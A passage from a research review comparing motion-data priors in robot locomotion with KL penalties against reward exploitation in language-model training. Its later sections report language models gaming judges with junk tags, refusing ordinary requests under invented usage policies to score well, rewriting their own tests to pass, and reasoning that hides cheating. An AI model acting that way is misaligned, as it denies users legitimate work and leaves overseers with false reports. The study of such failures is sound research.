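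The paper gives no separate figures for oscillation, smoothness or energy. Its claim of smoother and more efficient movement is based on a higher average reward, 26.3 with the reference gait and 23.7 without. That total seems to include the reward for following the gait, which only one of the two policies was trained on, so it can't show that the movement was better in other respects. All the results come from simulation.

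#### A robot in costume

*Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) applied AMP to Cosmo, an entertainment robot with protective shells and a head that makes up 16% of its weight. The reference data consisted of human walking, a standing pose, and recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional controller.

When the team left out the standing pose, the robot nearly jumped as it started to walk. When they left out the recordings of the conventional controller, it took rapid, ineffective steps and barely lifted its feet. Those recordings were not of humans, so the second test shows that the human walking clips were not enough to prevent this fault. The team did not train a version without any reference data.

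AMP also didn't make the safety rewards unnecessary. Without a reward for foot height or a penalty for stumbling, the robot's feet hit the ground with dangerous spikes of force, even with the AMP reward active. The human recordings contain no information about Cosmo's foot shells, and the retargeting ignored the shells too, so they overlapped in the reference motion. Raising the weight of the style reward from 0.4 to 0.9 gave a slightly lower safety score (0.68 instead of 0.72, where 1 is best), though the difference was smaller than the spread in the results.

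### When people judge the motion

The largest comparison used human raters. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body, without training it for any particular task. The model learned a large family of policies, each with its own code, while a penalty computed with a discriminator pushed the family toward 29 hours of human motion capture. The penalty estimates a KL divergence between the states that the policies visit and the recorded ones, so it compares occupancy and, unlike AMP's style reward, has no built-in upper limit.

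Given a new reward function, the program averages the rewards of sampled states, each multiplied by that state's learned representation:

$$z_r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

The result $z_r$ is the code for the policy to run, which needs no further training. The team compared these policies with ones trained from scratch on each reward, without motion data, using TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

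On 45 reward functions, such as moving in a given direction or standing with one hand raised, TD3 had an average score of 249.7 and Meta Motivo 151.7. Fifty raters then watched each pair of videos without knowing which method produced which. They thought the two did the tasks about equally often, even though TD3's score was 65% higher. They judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For nine tasks that combined walking with raising the arms, about 98% of raters found Meta Motivo more natural.

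In another 50 tasks, the body had to reach a given pose. TD3 reached it in 98% of attempts and Meta Motivo in 48%, by the automatic measure. But raters found Meta Motivo more human-like in 69% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 6%.

The team also wrote some deliberately vague rewards. One counted any horizontal speed above about 1.4 m/s as running, in any direction and by any means. TD3 met this requirement with completely unnatural movements, while Meta Motivo ran forward, probably because most of the running in the recordings is forward. A person asking for a run would probably want that too, so the data supplied part of the request that the reward left out.

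#### Is this a fair test of the data?

TD3 and Meta Motivo differed in more than motion data. TD3 optimized each reward directly, whereas Meta Motivo selected a policy from a family it had already learned. Meta Motivo therefore put much less optimization pressure on any one reward, which alone should reduce exploitation. For the videos, the team also trained TD3 three times per task and used the run with the best score. If high scores come partly from exploits, choosing the best run favors runs that contain them.

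As a control, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained Meta Motivo without the motion data. The model learned little more than how to stand up briefly, and scored 24.5. The data was evidently necessary for learning useful movement, but we can't tell from a model that can barely stand whether the data also prevents exploitation. A cleaner test would be to train TD3 on each reward with and without a penalty for departing from the recordings.

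A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to this. The team tried METRA, an algorithm that rewards a body for learning different behaviors. In every run, the simulated human fell over and lay still in a variety of positions. It did well on the training objectives, because lying in different positions counts as diverse behavior. With an added reward for resembling the motion data, it learned to move in different directions, and its average score on the 45 reward functions rose from 6.4 to 38.0.

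This shows fairly directly that human data can block an unwanted solution. But the team also fixed the problem without human data, by measuring diversity only by the speed of the pelvis. Lying still then no longer counted as diverse, and the body again learned to travel in different directions. As with the robot dog, an engineer who knew about the exploit could also fix it by changing the reward.

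### What else was restraining these policies?

Motion data is rarely the only constraint on a simulated body, so it is hard to say how much it contributes to preventing reward exploitation.

Many training programs vary the simulated physics from one episode to the next, a technique called *domain randomization*. A policy then can't rely on a trick that works only at one level of friction. Escontrela and colleagues varied friction between 0.35 and 1.65, changed the robot's mass by up to a kilogram and gave it random pushes. If the policy with only the task reward trained under the same conditions, as their description suggests, randomization was not enough to stop the vibration. They also started training episodes from poses in the dog recordings, which gives a policy practice in natural positions whatever its reward. They didn't test the effect of these starting poses separately.

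Limits on the body matter too. Tirinzoni and colleagues restricted their simulated human's joint ranges and torques because earlier versions had been unrealistically strong. TD3 still learned unnatural movements within those limits, but these might have been worse without the limits.

Recent systems also keep many of the hand-written penalties that AMP could in principle replace. The reward in *RuN* has terms for energy, smoothness, sliding feet and contact force. *TAGA* (2026), which describes a humanoid that chooses where to look as it crosses rough terrain, adds an AMP reward to penalties on torque, joint acceleration and changes in action. *ReLoco* (2026) does the same for a humanoid that walks and gets up after falls. Its AMP reward switches off when the robot is upright and the commanded motion is small, so the penalties then apply without it.

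Engineers keep both motion data and penalties, which suggests that they don't trust motion data to prevent every fault. This doesn't show that both are necessary, since few of these projects test what happens without the penalties. Combining them can also cause problems. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports that adding AMP to a full set of hand-written style rewards produced policies that followed commands poorly or lost any coherent gait.

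The choice between reward design and imitation depends partly on what each requires. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes reward design as requiring expertise and a lot of engineering effort, and imitation as depending on the quality and coverage of the recordings. The better choice can also vary with the gait. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, a humanoid learned to jump without an adversarial motion prior (AMP).

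### Does the data have to come from people?

The clearest success used motion data from a dog, and part of Cosmo's data came from a conventional controller. Other projects use no recordings of living things.

In *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, Liu and Lau (2025) first trained a simple walker, a block on two springy legs, and then trained a simulated humanoid with a discriminator that compared its body height and foot movements with the walker's. A humanoid trained only to move forward took asymmetric steps and hardly lifted its feet. The one trained with the discriminator had a more symmetrical stride and cleared the ground better. Its average error relative to the simple walker's gait was also 44% lower, but this mostly shows that the imitation worked.

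*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computed its reference motions by *trajectory optimization*, which searches for efficient movements that obey the laws of physics. Its discriminator took momentum and contact forces as inputs instead of poses. Compared with AMP's humanoid, *ADP*'s withstood pushes about 17% stronger, recovered in roughly half the time and followed speed commands with 35% less error. *ADP* changed both the source of the data and the discriminator's inputs, so we can't credit the improvement to the source alone.

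These results cast doubt on the idea that motion data prevents exploits because it comes from humans. A vibrating gait depends on forces that only a faulty simulator provides, so it won't appear in recordings of any real body, whether human, dog or robot. A simple model or an optimizer can also supply suitable references, provided its own physics doesn't reward the same exploit.

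## When does motion data hold a body back or fail to constrain it?

A motion prior holds a body back when the task needs movement that the recordings lack, or when the recorded body is built differently from the simulated one. It fails to constrain a body when poor movement still matches the recordings well enough to earn the reward. Engineers have remedies for most of these problems, but none helps them use a prior to detect a badly chosen task reward.

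### Movement that nobody recorded

*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* argues that AMP helps with steady, repetitive gaits and gets in the way of explosive ones. The team trained a 12-joint pair of robot legs in five gaits and used AMP for only three. The combined reward was

$$r=(1-\beta)\,\alpha\,r^S+\beta\,r^{\text{task}},$$

where $r^S$ is the usual style reward between 0 and 1. The team chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each gait, so the style term could add at most $(1-\beta)\,\alpha$ per step.

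| Gait | Most that style could add per step | Steps to converge | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.06 | 2,500 | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.18 | 2,500 | 97% |
| Stair climbing | 0.06 | 5,200 | 85% |
| Running | 0 (no AMP) | 3,000 | 96% |
| Jumping | 0 (no AMP) | 3,000 | 83% |

The argument is plausible, but these figures don't test it because they compare different gaits instead of the same gait with and without AMP. The abstract reports that selective use beats using AMP for all five gaits, but the paper gives no figures for policies trained that way. Its claim that a strong prior would turn running into something like a fast walk is a prediction.

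The team also rewarded all five policies, including those for running and jumping, for following a hand-written reference motion, which for the jump was a scripted squat, takeoff, flight and landing. Even with this reference, the jump reward needed a penalty to stop the robot from making small hops when it should have been standing. We can't tell from these results how the robot would have jumped with no reference at all.

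Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, trained a GR1 humanoid to walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, using reference motion recorded only on flat ground. When the style reward made up half of the total reward weight, the policy imitated the recordings well but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. A policy trained without the style reward managed both but moved less like the recordings.

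Simulated characters can sometimes learn movements that are missing from their motion data. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a character that tracked a clip of someone landing on level ground learned to jump off a two-meter ledge. Another, given only a clip of walking straight ahead, learned to turn along a winding beam. A simulated Atlas robot also learned to climb stairs from a flat-ground clip, though with an awkward gait.

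Engineers can sometimes make the missing data themselves. Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*, taught a four-legged robot with wheels to stand on its hind legs and sit down again. With hand-written rewards alone, it sat down well in simulation, but the real robot fell forward hard enough to exceed the safe torque in its knees. The team then recorded the robot standing up and used the reversed motion as the reference for sitting down. With this reference, the robot squatted before tipping forward, which softened the impact.

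### Recordings that offer a choice

When the recordings contain several ways to do a task, Vollenweider and colleagues warn that an AMP policy may learn the easiest one or a hybrid. They don't measure how often this happens, but the style reward roughly explains why it could.

Suppose half of the recordings show one gait and half show another. A policy that uses only one gait produces its movements twice as often as they appear in the recordings. Under an ideal discriminator, its style reward is $1-(2/3)^2$, or about 0.56 per step, compared with 0.75 for a policy that uses both gaits equally. If style and task have equal weights, dropping the harder gait increases the total reward if it raises the average task reward by more than 0.19. A hybrid of the two gaits should get almost no style reward from an ideal discriminator, because the recordings don't contain it. Real discriminators are smoother,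 so training probably still produces some hybrids.

Tracking rewards can also let a policy ignore some of its motion data. *DeepMimic* describes a version that scores the character against several clips and keeps only the best score at each moment. This worked for a set of similar walks and turns. With clips as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy sometimes learned only some of them, since performing one clip well was enough to earn the full reward.

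Vollenweider and colleagues address this problem by training a separate discriminator for each style. The policy receives a style command as an extra input, and only the discriminator for that style scores its movement. The policy therefore earns little by performing the easier style when commanded to perform the harder one. A policy that learned three skills this way needed about 300 more training rounds to reach its maximum reward for standing up than one that learned only that skill, but it ended up performing equally well. The team's reference motion came from another trained policy, an optimizer and the stand-up motion played in reverse, not from people or animals.

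Two recent humanoid systems use similar designs. *SkillX* (2026) gives each soccer skill its own discriminator and blends their rewards when the robot changes from one skill to another. *T-GMP* (2026) uses one discriminator but also gives it the terrain as input, so that the styles for different surfaces don't merge.

A policy can also drop part of a single gait. Wen and colleagues found that their policies tended to repeat one segment of the walking cycle, especially when the recordings were a poor fit for the task. They added a mirror image of every movement to the discriminator's training data and averaged the style reward over each movement and its mirror image. This raised the humanoid's symmetry score, where 1 is perfect symmetry, from 0.74 to 0.81 on stairs and from 0.64 to 0.72 on stepping stones.

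### Too much weight or too little

*DeepMimic* compares characters trained with only the imitation reward, only the task reward, or both combined, with weights of 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the task. The table gives the share of attempts in which a character hit a target.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

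The character trained only to imitate a baseball pitch almost always missed the target. The one trained only on the task hit it most often, but did so by running up to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. An engineer who chose the weight on imitation by success rate alone would therefore have removed the motion data.

Between the extremes, the effect of the weight can be small. Flores Alvarez and colleagues trained their costumed robot with four style weights, using five random seeds for each:

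| Style weight | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| Task score | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.742 |
| Style match (closer to 0 is better) | −0.420 | −0.412 | −0.372 | −0.378 |

Safety fell steadily as the weight on the style reward rose, though by less than the spread in the results. Style improved by slightly more than its spread of about 0.03. The team didn't test weights below 0.4, so the sweep doesn't show how little style reward would be enough to prevent strange movement.

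Another option is to start with a strong prior and weaken it during training. Ates and Morgul (2025), in *Human Imitated Bipedal Locomotion with Frequency Based Gait Generator Network*, tried this on a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a single plane. They trained it on level ground and gentle slopes, then tested it on steeper ramps and two kinds of rough ground. The table converts their squared speed errors into typical errors.

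| Weight of imitation during training | Speed error (m/s) | Success on ramps | Success on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.18 | 92% | 65% and 83% |
| Falls by 25% | 0.06 | 85% | 47% and 58% |
| Falls by 50% | 0.17 | 96% | 47% and 60% |
| No imitation reward | 0.06 | 95% | 47% and 68% |

Keeping the imitation reward at full strength gave the best results on rough ground, which the walker had never trained on. The policy trained without the imitation reward matched speed commands much better and did slightly better on ramps, but its gait was unstable and unrealistic. The speed errors don't change smoothly as the imitation weight falls, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of them. The schedule also raised the task reward's weight by as much as it lowered the imitation reward's, so the two effects are hard to separate.

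#### Setting a floor on the task reward

Wen and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint. Their method, ConsMimic, maximizes the style reward among policies that still do well on the task:

$$\max_\pi\; v^{\text{style}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^{\text{task}}(\pi)\ge \alpha\,v^{\text{task}}_{\text{best}}$$

Here $v$ is the expected total reward of each kind, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best known task performance that the policy must keep. The program first trains on the task reward alone to estimate the best performance, and raises the estimate if a later policy does better. Whenever the policy falls below the required fraction, the program shifts weight from the style reward to the task reward. On the GR1 humanoid, the resulting policy performed the task nearly as well as one trained without the style reward, and imitated the motion data better than any fixed-weight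 policy that could do the task.

On a real ANYmal robot, the method reduced mechanical work from 1,337 to 1,143 joules per run. The spread was about 500 joules, so the reduction is uncertain.

This remedy protects the task reward, which is a problem if the policy is exploiting that reward. Escontrela and colleagues' robot dog learned to vibrate when it was trained on the task alone. At 1.6 m/s, a floor at 95% of the vibrating policy's speed reward would have ruled out both policies that walked. Wen and colleagues' task reward penalizes torque, acceleration and power, which makes this sort of exploit less likely.

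*AMOR* (2025) instead leaves the choice of weights until after training. It trains one policy that accepts any weighting of seven reward terms as an input, so engineers can adjust the weights while watching the result. On a real two-legged robot, engineers increased the weight on smoothness to reduce jitter that had not been apparent in simulation, though this approach relies on someone noticing the fault.

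### A body that doesn't match

Retargeting can produce motion that no physical robot could perform. In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects policies that track a clip. They fitted 21 human motions to a Unitree G1 humanoid with three retargeting programs, added a version from the robot's manufacturer, and trained a separate policy on each retargeted motion.

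For 14 of the motions, the choice of program hardly mattered. Some of the others failed badly:

- **Ground penetration.** One program, PHC, put parts of the robot below the floor in two long dances, by 60 centimeters in one case. The policies trained on these clips never finished the dance in the standard test, while those trained on the other versions almost always did.
- **Intersecting legs.** Another program, ProtoMotions, made the robot's legs pass through each other in a run with sudden stops. Its policy completed 20% of attempts, compared with 98% and 100% for the two best versions.
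- **Sudden jumps.** The team's own program, GMR, made the waist angle jump in one dance. The policy succeeded in 96% of attempts in the simulator it had trained in, but only 51% in a second simulator.

Araújo and colleagues trace many of these errors to the way the programs rescale the human body. GMR scales each body part separately but uses a single factor for the distance the body travels, which prevents the feet from sliding. The starting frame also matters. Success with PHC's version of one turning motion rose from 14% to 100% when the clip started 49 frames later, in a pose the robot could reach safely.

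AMP may tolerate such errors better, because the policy doesn't have to match any particular frame. But if the feet slide in the retargeted data, the discriminator will learn to score sliding feet as realistic. It may also miss a body that has sunk into the floor, because AMP's original features leave out the character's position in the world.

Differences in weight and strength can make a motion harder to copy even when the poses are sound. In *DeepMimic*, the simulated Atlas robot weighed almost four times as much as the standard character. Given the same joint rotations to copy, it walked just as accurately (both scored 0.99 out of 1), but it scored 0.48 on a spinning kick, compared with 0.75 for the standard character.

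### A backflip without the flip

A policy can also score well on imitation without performing the main action in the clip. *DeepMimic* normally starts each training episode at a random frame of the clip, so a character learning a backflip sometimes begins in mid-air. When every episode started from the same pose, the character never learned to flip. It made a small hop backward and stayed upright, yet it scored 0.730, compared with 0.791 for a character trained with random starts. The hop probably matched the clip well enough before takeoff and after landing to earn most of the reward.

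Random starts led the character to perform the full flip without any change to the reward, because it could now discover how much more reward the flip would bring. The two scores are so close that someone who saw only them might not have noticed the missing flip. Learned discriminators also have weaknesses, and *ASE* (2022) notes that policies trained against a fixed discriminator often exploit its quirks.

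### Natural movement toward the wrong goal

A motion prior can only compare a policy's movement with recorded movement. Peng and colleagues designed AMP to separate what a character should do, which the task reward specifies, from how it should move, which the prior specifies. Because the prior doesn't depend on the goal, it can't detect a mistake in the goal.

Without its task reward, Li and colleagues' humanoid moved almost as naturally as it did with the reward, but it missed the commanded speed by an average of 1.69 m/s. Forward commands ranged from 0 to 2.5 m/s, so a robot that stood still would have missed by only about 1.25 m/s if the test speeds were evenly spread. The motion generator still received the speed command, so the reference poses suited the speed, but no reward depended on how fast the body traveled.

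That robot had no task reward, and a wrong one could be harder to notice. Suppose a hospital trains a humanoid to carry medicine to patients, using AMP and a reward for distance walked, on the assumption that walking farther means making more deliveries. The robot could learn to walk laps of the longest corridor without stopping at any door. Its gait could be smooth, efficient and very close to the recordings. The discriminator receives only the body's pose and speed at two successive moments, so it would reward these laps as highly as a real delivery round. Increasing the style weight might make the robot walk more naturally, but it wouldn't make it deliver the medicine.

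## Has the KL penalty stopped language models from exploiting their rewards?

The KL penalty has sometimes stopped language models from exploiting their rewards, mostly when another model gives the reward. In one experiment with a small language model as the judge, training without a penalty ruined the policy's performance in mathematics, while training with one improved it. In other tests with learned rewards, the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. When rule-based checks give the reward, the penalty has mostly slowed learning. The penalty also does little to prevent an exploit that the reference policy already uses.

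### A gold scorer in place of people

Researchers need some measure of the true reward to tell whether a policy is exploiting its reward, and paying people to rate thousands of answers is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. This model chose between the two answers in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller models.

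As a policy moved away from its starting point, the small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

The team measured this for reinforcement learning and for *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the policy's ordinary ones is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fit these curves:

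$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

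The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The reinforcement learning curve falls slowly at first after its peak. According to the formula, a policy at twice the peak's KL keeps about 92% of its best gold score, and a policy at 7.4 times the peak's KL has the same gold score as the initial policy.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, since gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

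*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods, such as direct preference optimization, that train the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. These methods still over-optimize, even though they indirectly optimize a KL-constrained objective.

### Is the penalty just a way to stop early?

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle closer to the start, which they compare to stopping training early. The penalty did increase the small reward model's score at a given distance, but none of that increase was real improvement, because the gold score stayed the same.

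In replies under Gao's online summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the team says it is less sure of this result than of its other findings, because the result changed with other training settings. The team also explains that early stopping alone could have reached any point on the gold curve.

The KL penalty could be useful even if it is only a form of early stopping. But a developer without a gold scorer doesn't know which coefficient would stop the policy in the right place, just as they don't know when to stop training.

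A more recent test had a similar result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the gold scorer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to maximize the judge's scores. The policies exploited the judge in a similar way at every KL coefficient tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). A large enough coefficient would prevent this by holding the policy at its starting point, but the team didn't test any above 0.1.

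The same project shows a weakness of gold scorers. Some of its policies, trained without a KL penalty on rewards from judges that reason before scoring, got high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that banned it, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy replied that it could not write any text, and gpt-oss-120b gave it 9 out of 9. A high gold score is therefore weaker evidence of a good answer than the name suggests, including in results that favor the KL penalty.

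### Three kinds of reward

Ackermann and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on three kinds of reward:

- **A reward model.** On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, the reward model learned from the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model then judged the policy's final answers against reference answers.
- **A language model as judge.** On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared each answer with the correct one and gave a score from 1 to 5.
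- **A rule.** Also on GSM8K, a program checked the final answer and the format.

The table shows the share of comparisons won on AlpacaFarm and the share of problems solved on GSM8K.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
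| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | Not tested | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | Not tested | 67.8% |
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | Not tested | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | Not tested | 75.7% |

With the reward model, the KL penalty helped at every model size. The team also stopped each of these runs early, based on its win rate on training prompts, so the penalty seems to have provided a benefit that early stopping did not. This disagrees with Gao and colleagues' result, but not decisively. The team tried several KL coefficients and kept the best, which tilts the comparison in the penalty's favor. The win rate with a KL penalty also ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% when the team repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model, from supervised fine-tuning onward.

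Training on the judge's scores produced the worst failure. Without a KL penalty, the share of problems the 1.5B policy solved fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In runs like this, the team saw policies fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give them high scores. The penalty prevented the collapse, but the policy still solved far fewer problems than one trained on the rule. For the 0.5B policy, the benefit of the penalty was no larger than the spread between runs.

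With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2% and hardly affected the 1.5B policy's. The team used an untuned coefficient of 0.05 in both GSM8K tests, and a smaller one might have lowered accuracy less. The result still fits many developers' decision to drop the penalty for rule-based rewards.

A rule-based reward can also distort training. This one gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for the format. Without regularization, the 0.5B policy focused too much on format, which is easier to learn, at the expense of accuracy.

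The standard KL penalty might have done better in these tests. Ackermann and colleagues put the KL term in the training loss, as does the formula in Liu and colleagues' paper, so the code in either project may have computed the reversed KL that Tang and Munos describe.

#### A penalty with no reference

*Gradient regularization* did best in every row of the table, and it does not compare the policy with human text or with any reference at all. It maximizes

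$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply the reward changes as the weights change. The idea is that an exploit is often a narrow spike in the proxy reward, so a slightly different answer would lose most of it, while good answers usually have good neighbors. Penalizing steepness steers training away from the spikes. In the judge experiments, the gradient did grow sharply as the exploitation began.

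The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, as in robotics, so it does not strictly apply to tokens. The method would also fail on an exploit that works in many similar answers. For example, a judge that scores flattery highly probably does so across many wordings. Still, these results suggest that closeness to the reference matters mainly as a rough indicator of where the reward is accurate, and that better indicators exist.

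### Resetting the reference

*Reference resets* keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, usually every 200 steps in these experiments. In theory, as with any moving reference, $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ should end at the same policy as one long run with the original reference and coefficient $\beta/k$.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold scorer. One run reset the reference policy and used a KL coefficient of 0.3, and another kept the reference frozen and used 0.06. After 1,200 steps, their proxy rewards were about the same, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient matched the resets. A coefficient that shrank on the matching schedule came closer but still fell short.

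| Win rate on summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The theory describes only where each round would end, not how the policy gets there. According to the team, the policy changes quickly after a reset and its reward soon levels off. If training continues, the gradient keeps shrinking, and the reward model becomes more accurate on the answers that the policy now writes. The next round starts from there, and its penalty keeps the policy near that region, which a weaker penalty toward the original model doesn't do. The difference may also have a more mundane cause, since the $\beta/k$ result does not hold for the reversed KL that some software computes.

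Resetting the reference didn't always help, and for the two larger models on AlpacaFarm it did slightly worse than keeping the reference frozen. Resets also weaken the reference's link to human text, because after a few of them the KL penalty is keeping the policy close to a model that was itself trained on the proxy reward.

### When the model can rewrite its own test

None of these experiments let the policy tamper with the check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small coding environment to allow this. The model has to combine all the numbers it is given by arithmetic to reach a target. It gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore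 earn the proxy reward by changing the target or making the test always pass.

Six of the eight models they tested did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. Most of those six models now learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, though some did so only modestly and Llama-3.1-8B hardly at all. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, almost always by rewriting the test.

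Exploiting tests also spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterward. Some solutions just returned those tests' expected values.

Khalifa and colleagues don't report a KL coefficient or compare different ones, so their study doesn't test the penalty. It does show how a reference policy can fail to prevent cheating. Suppose the reference is the fine-tuned model, and it cheats in 1.2% of its answers, as its training data does. A policy that always cheats then has a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from the reference. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.09 against a reward of 1, so always cheating earns more than answering honestly for any policy whose honest answers pass less than about 91% of the time.

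In this environment, cleaning the data worked much better than one would expect of a KL penalty of that size. When the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any remedy they tried. Subtracting reward whenever a program detected tampering also worked well. Telling the model not to touch the test reduced cheating but also hurt honest performance, which fell to zero with the stricter wording.

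#### Why cheating can grow or shrink

For a pass-or-fail reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio of honest passes to cheats on each problem. On problems the model can't solve honestly, every pass is a cheat, so cheating should increase somewhat. But Qwen2.5-7B also stopped solving problems it could solve before, which the formula for the best policy does not predict.

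*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A network uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem can make it more likely on others. Training on problems whose checker rejects that answer makes it less likely again. A trick that works on every problem, such as rewriting the test, should therefore become more common, while one that works on a single problem should become rarer.

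One experiment used a tiny network, 64 multiplication problems and a faulty checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, training reduced this share to about 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, and at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points.

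A KL penalty pulls the share back toward its original value, whether training has raised or lowered it. When training was already removing wrong answers, a coefficient of 0.3 cancelled that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would reach without it. This is a toy model with about 100,000 weights, and Li and colleagues present the link to large language models as a hypothesis.

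#### A coding test that varied the coefficient

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports reward hacking in coding tasks across a range of open models and training settings. The same project compared KL coefficients of 0 and 0.02 for Olmo 32B. With the penalty, the model's written reasoning was more often unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect what the model was doing.

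That could be a serious side effect, because developers often read this reasoning to catch cheating. One plausible cause is that the reference almost never writes out a plan to cheat, so the penalty discourages the plan as well as the cheating. A long explanation can add many nats to the penalty, while a short line of code that exploits a test adds few. The project's own guess is that silent cheating reflects memorization, and that this may explain why the penalized model misbehaved less in other situations.

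### What the penalty costs

Image generators give the clearest measurement of the trade-off. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two automatic scores, one for rendering legible text and one for placing the right objects in a scene. Without a penalty, the model learned to make noisy images with blurred backgrounds that still scored well. The table also gives a measure of the images' diversity and their HPSv3 score, a learned estimate of human preference that was not used in training.

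| Task | Version | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Before training | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (objects) | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text | KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
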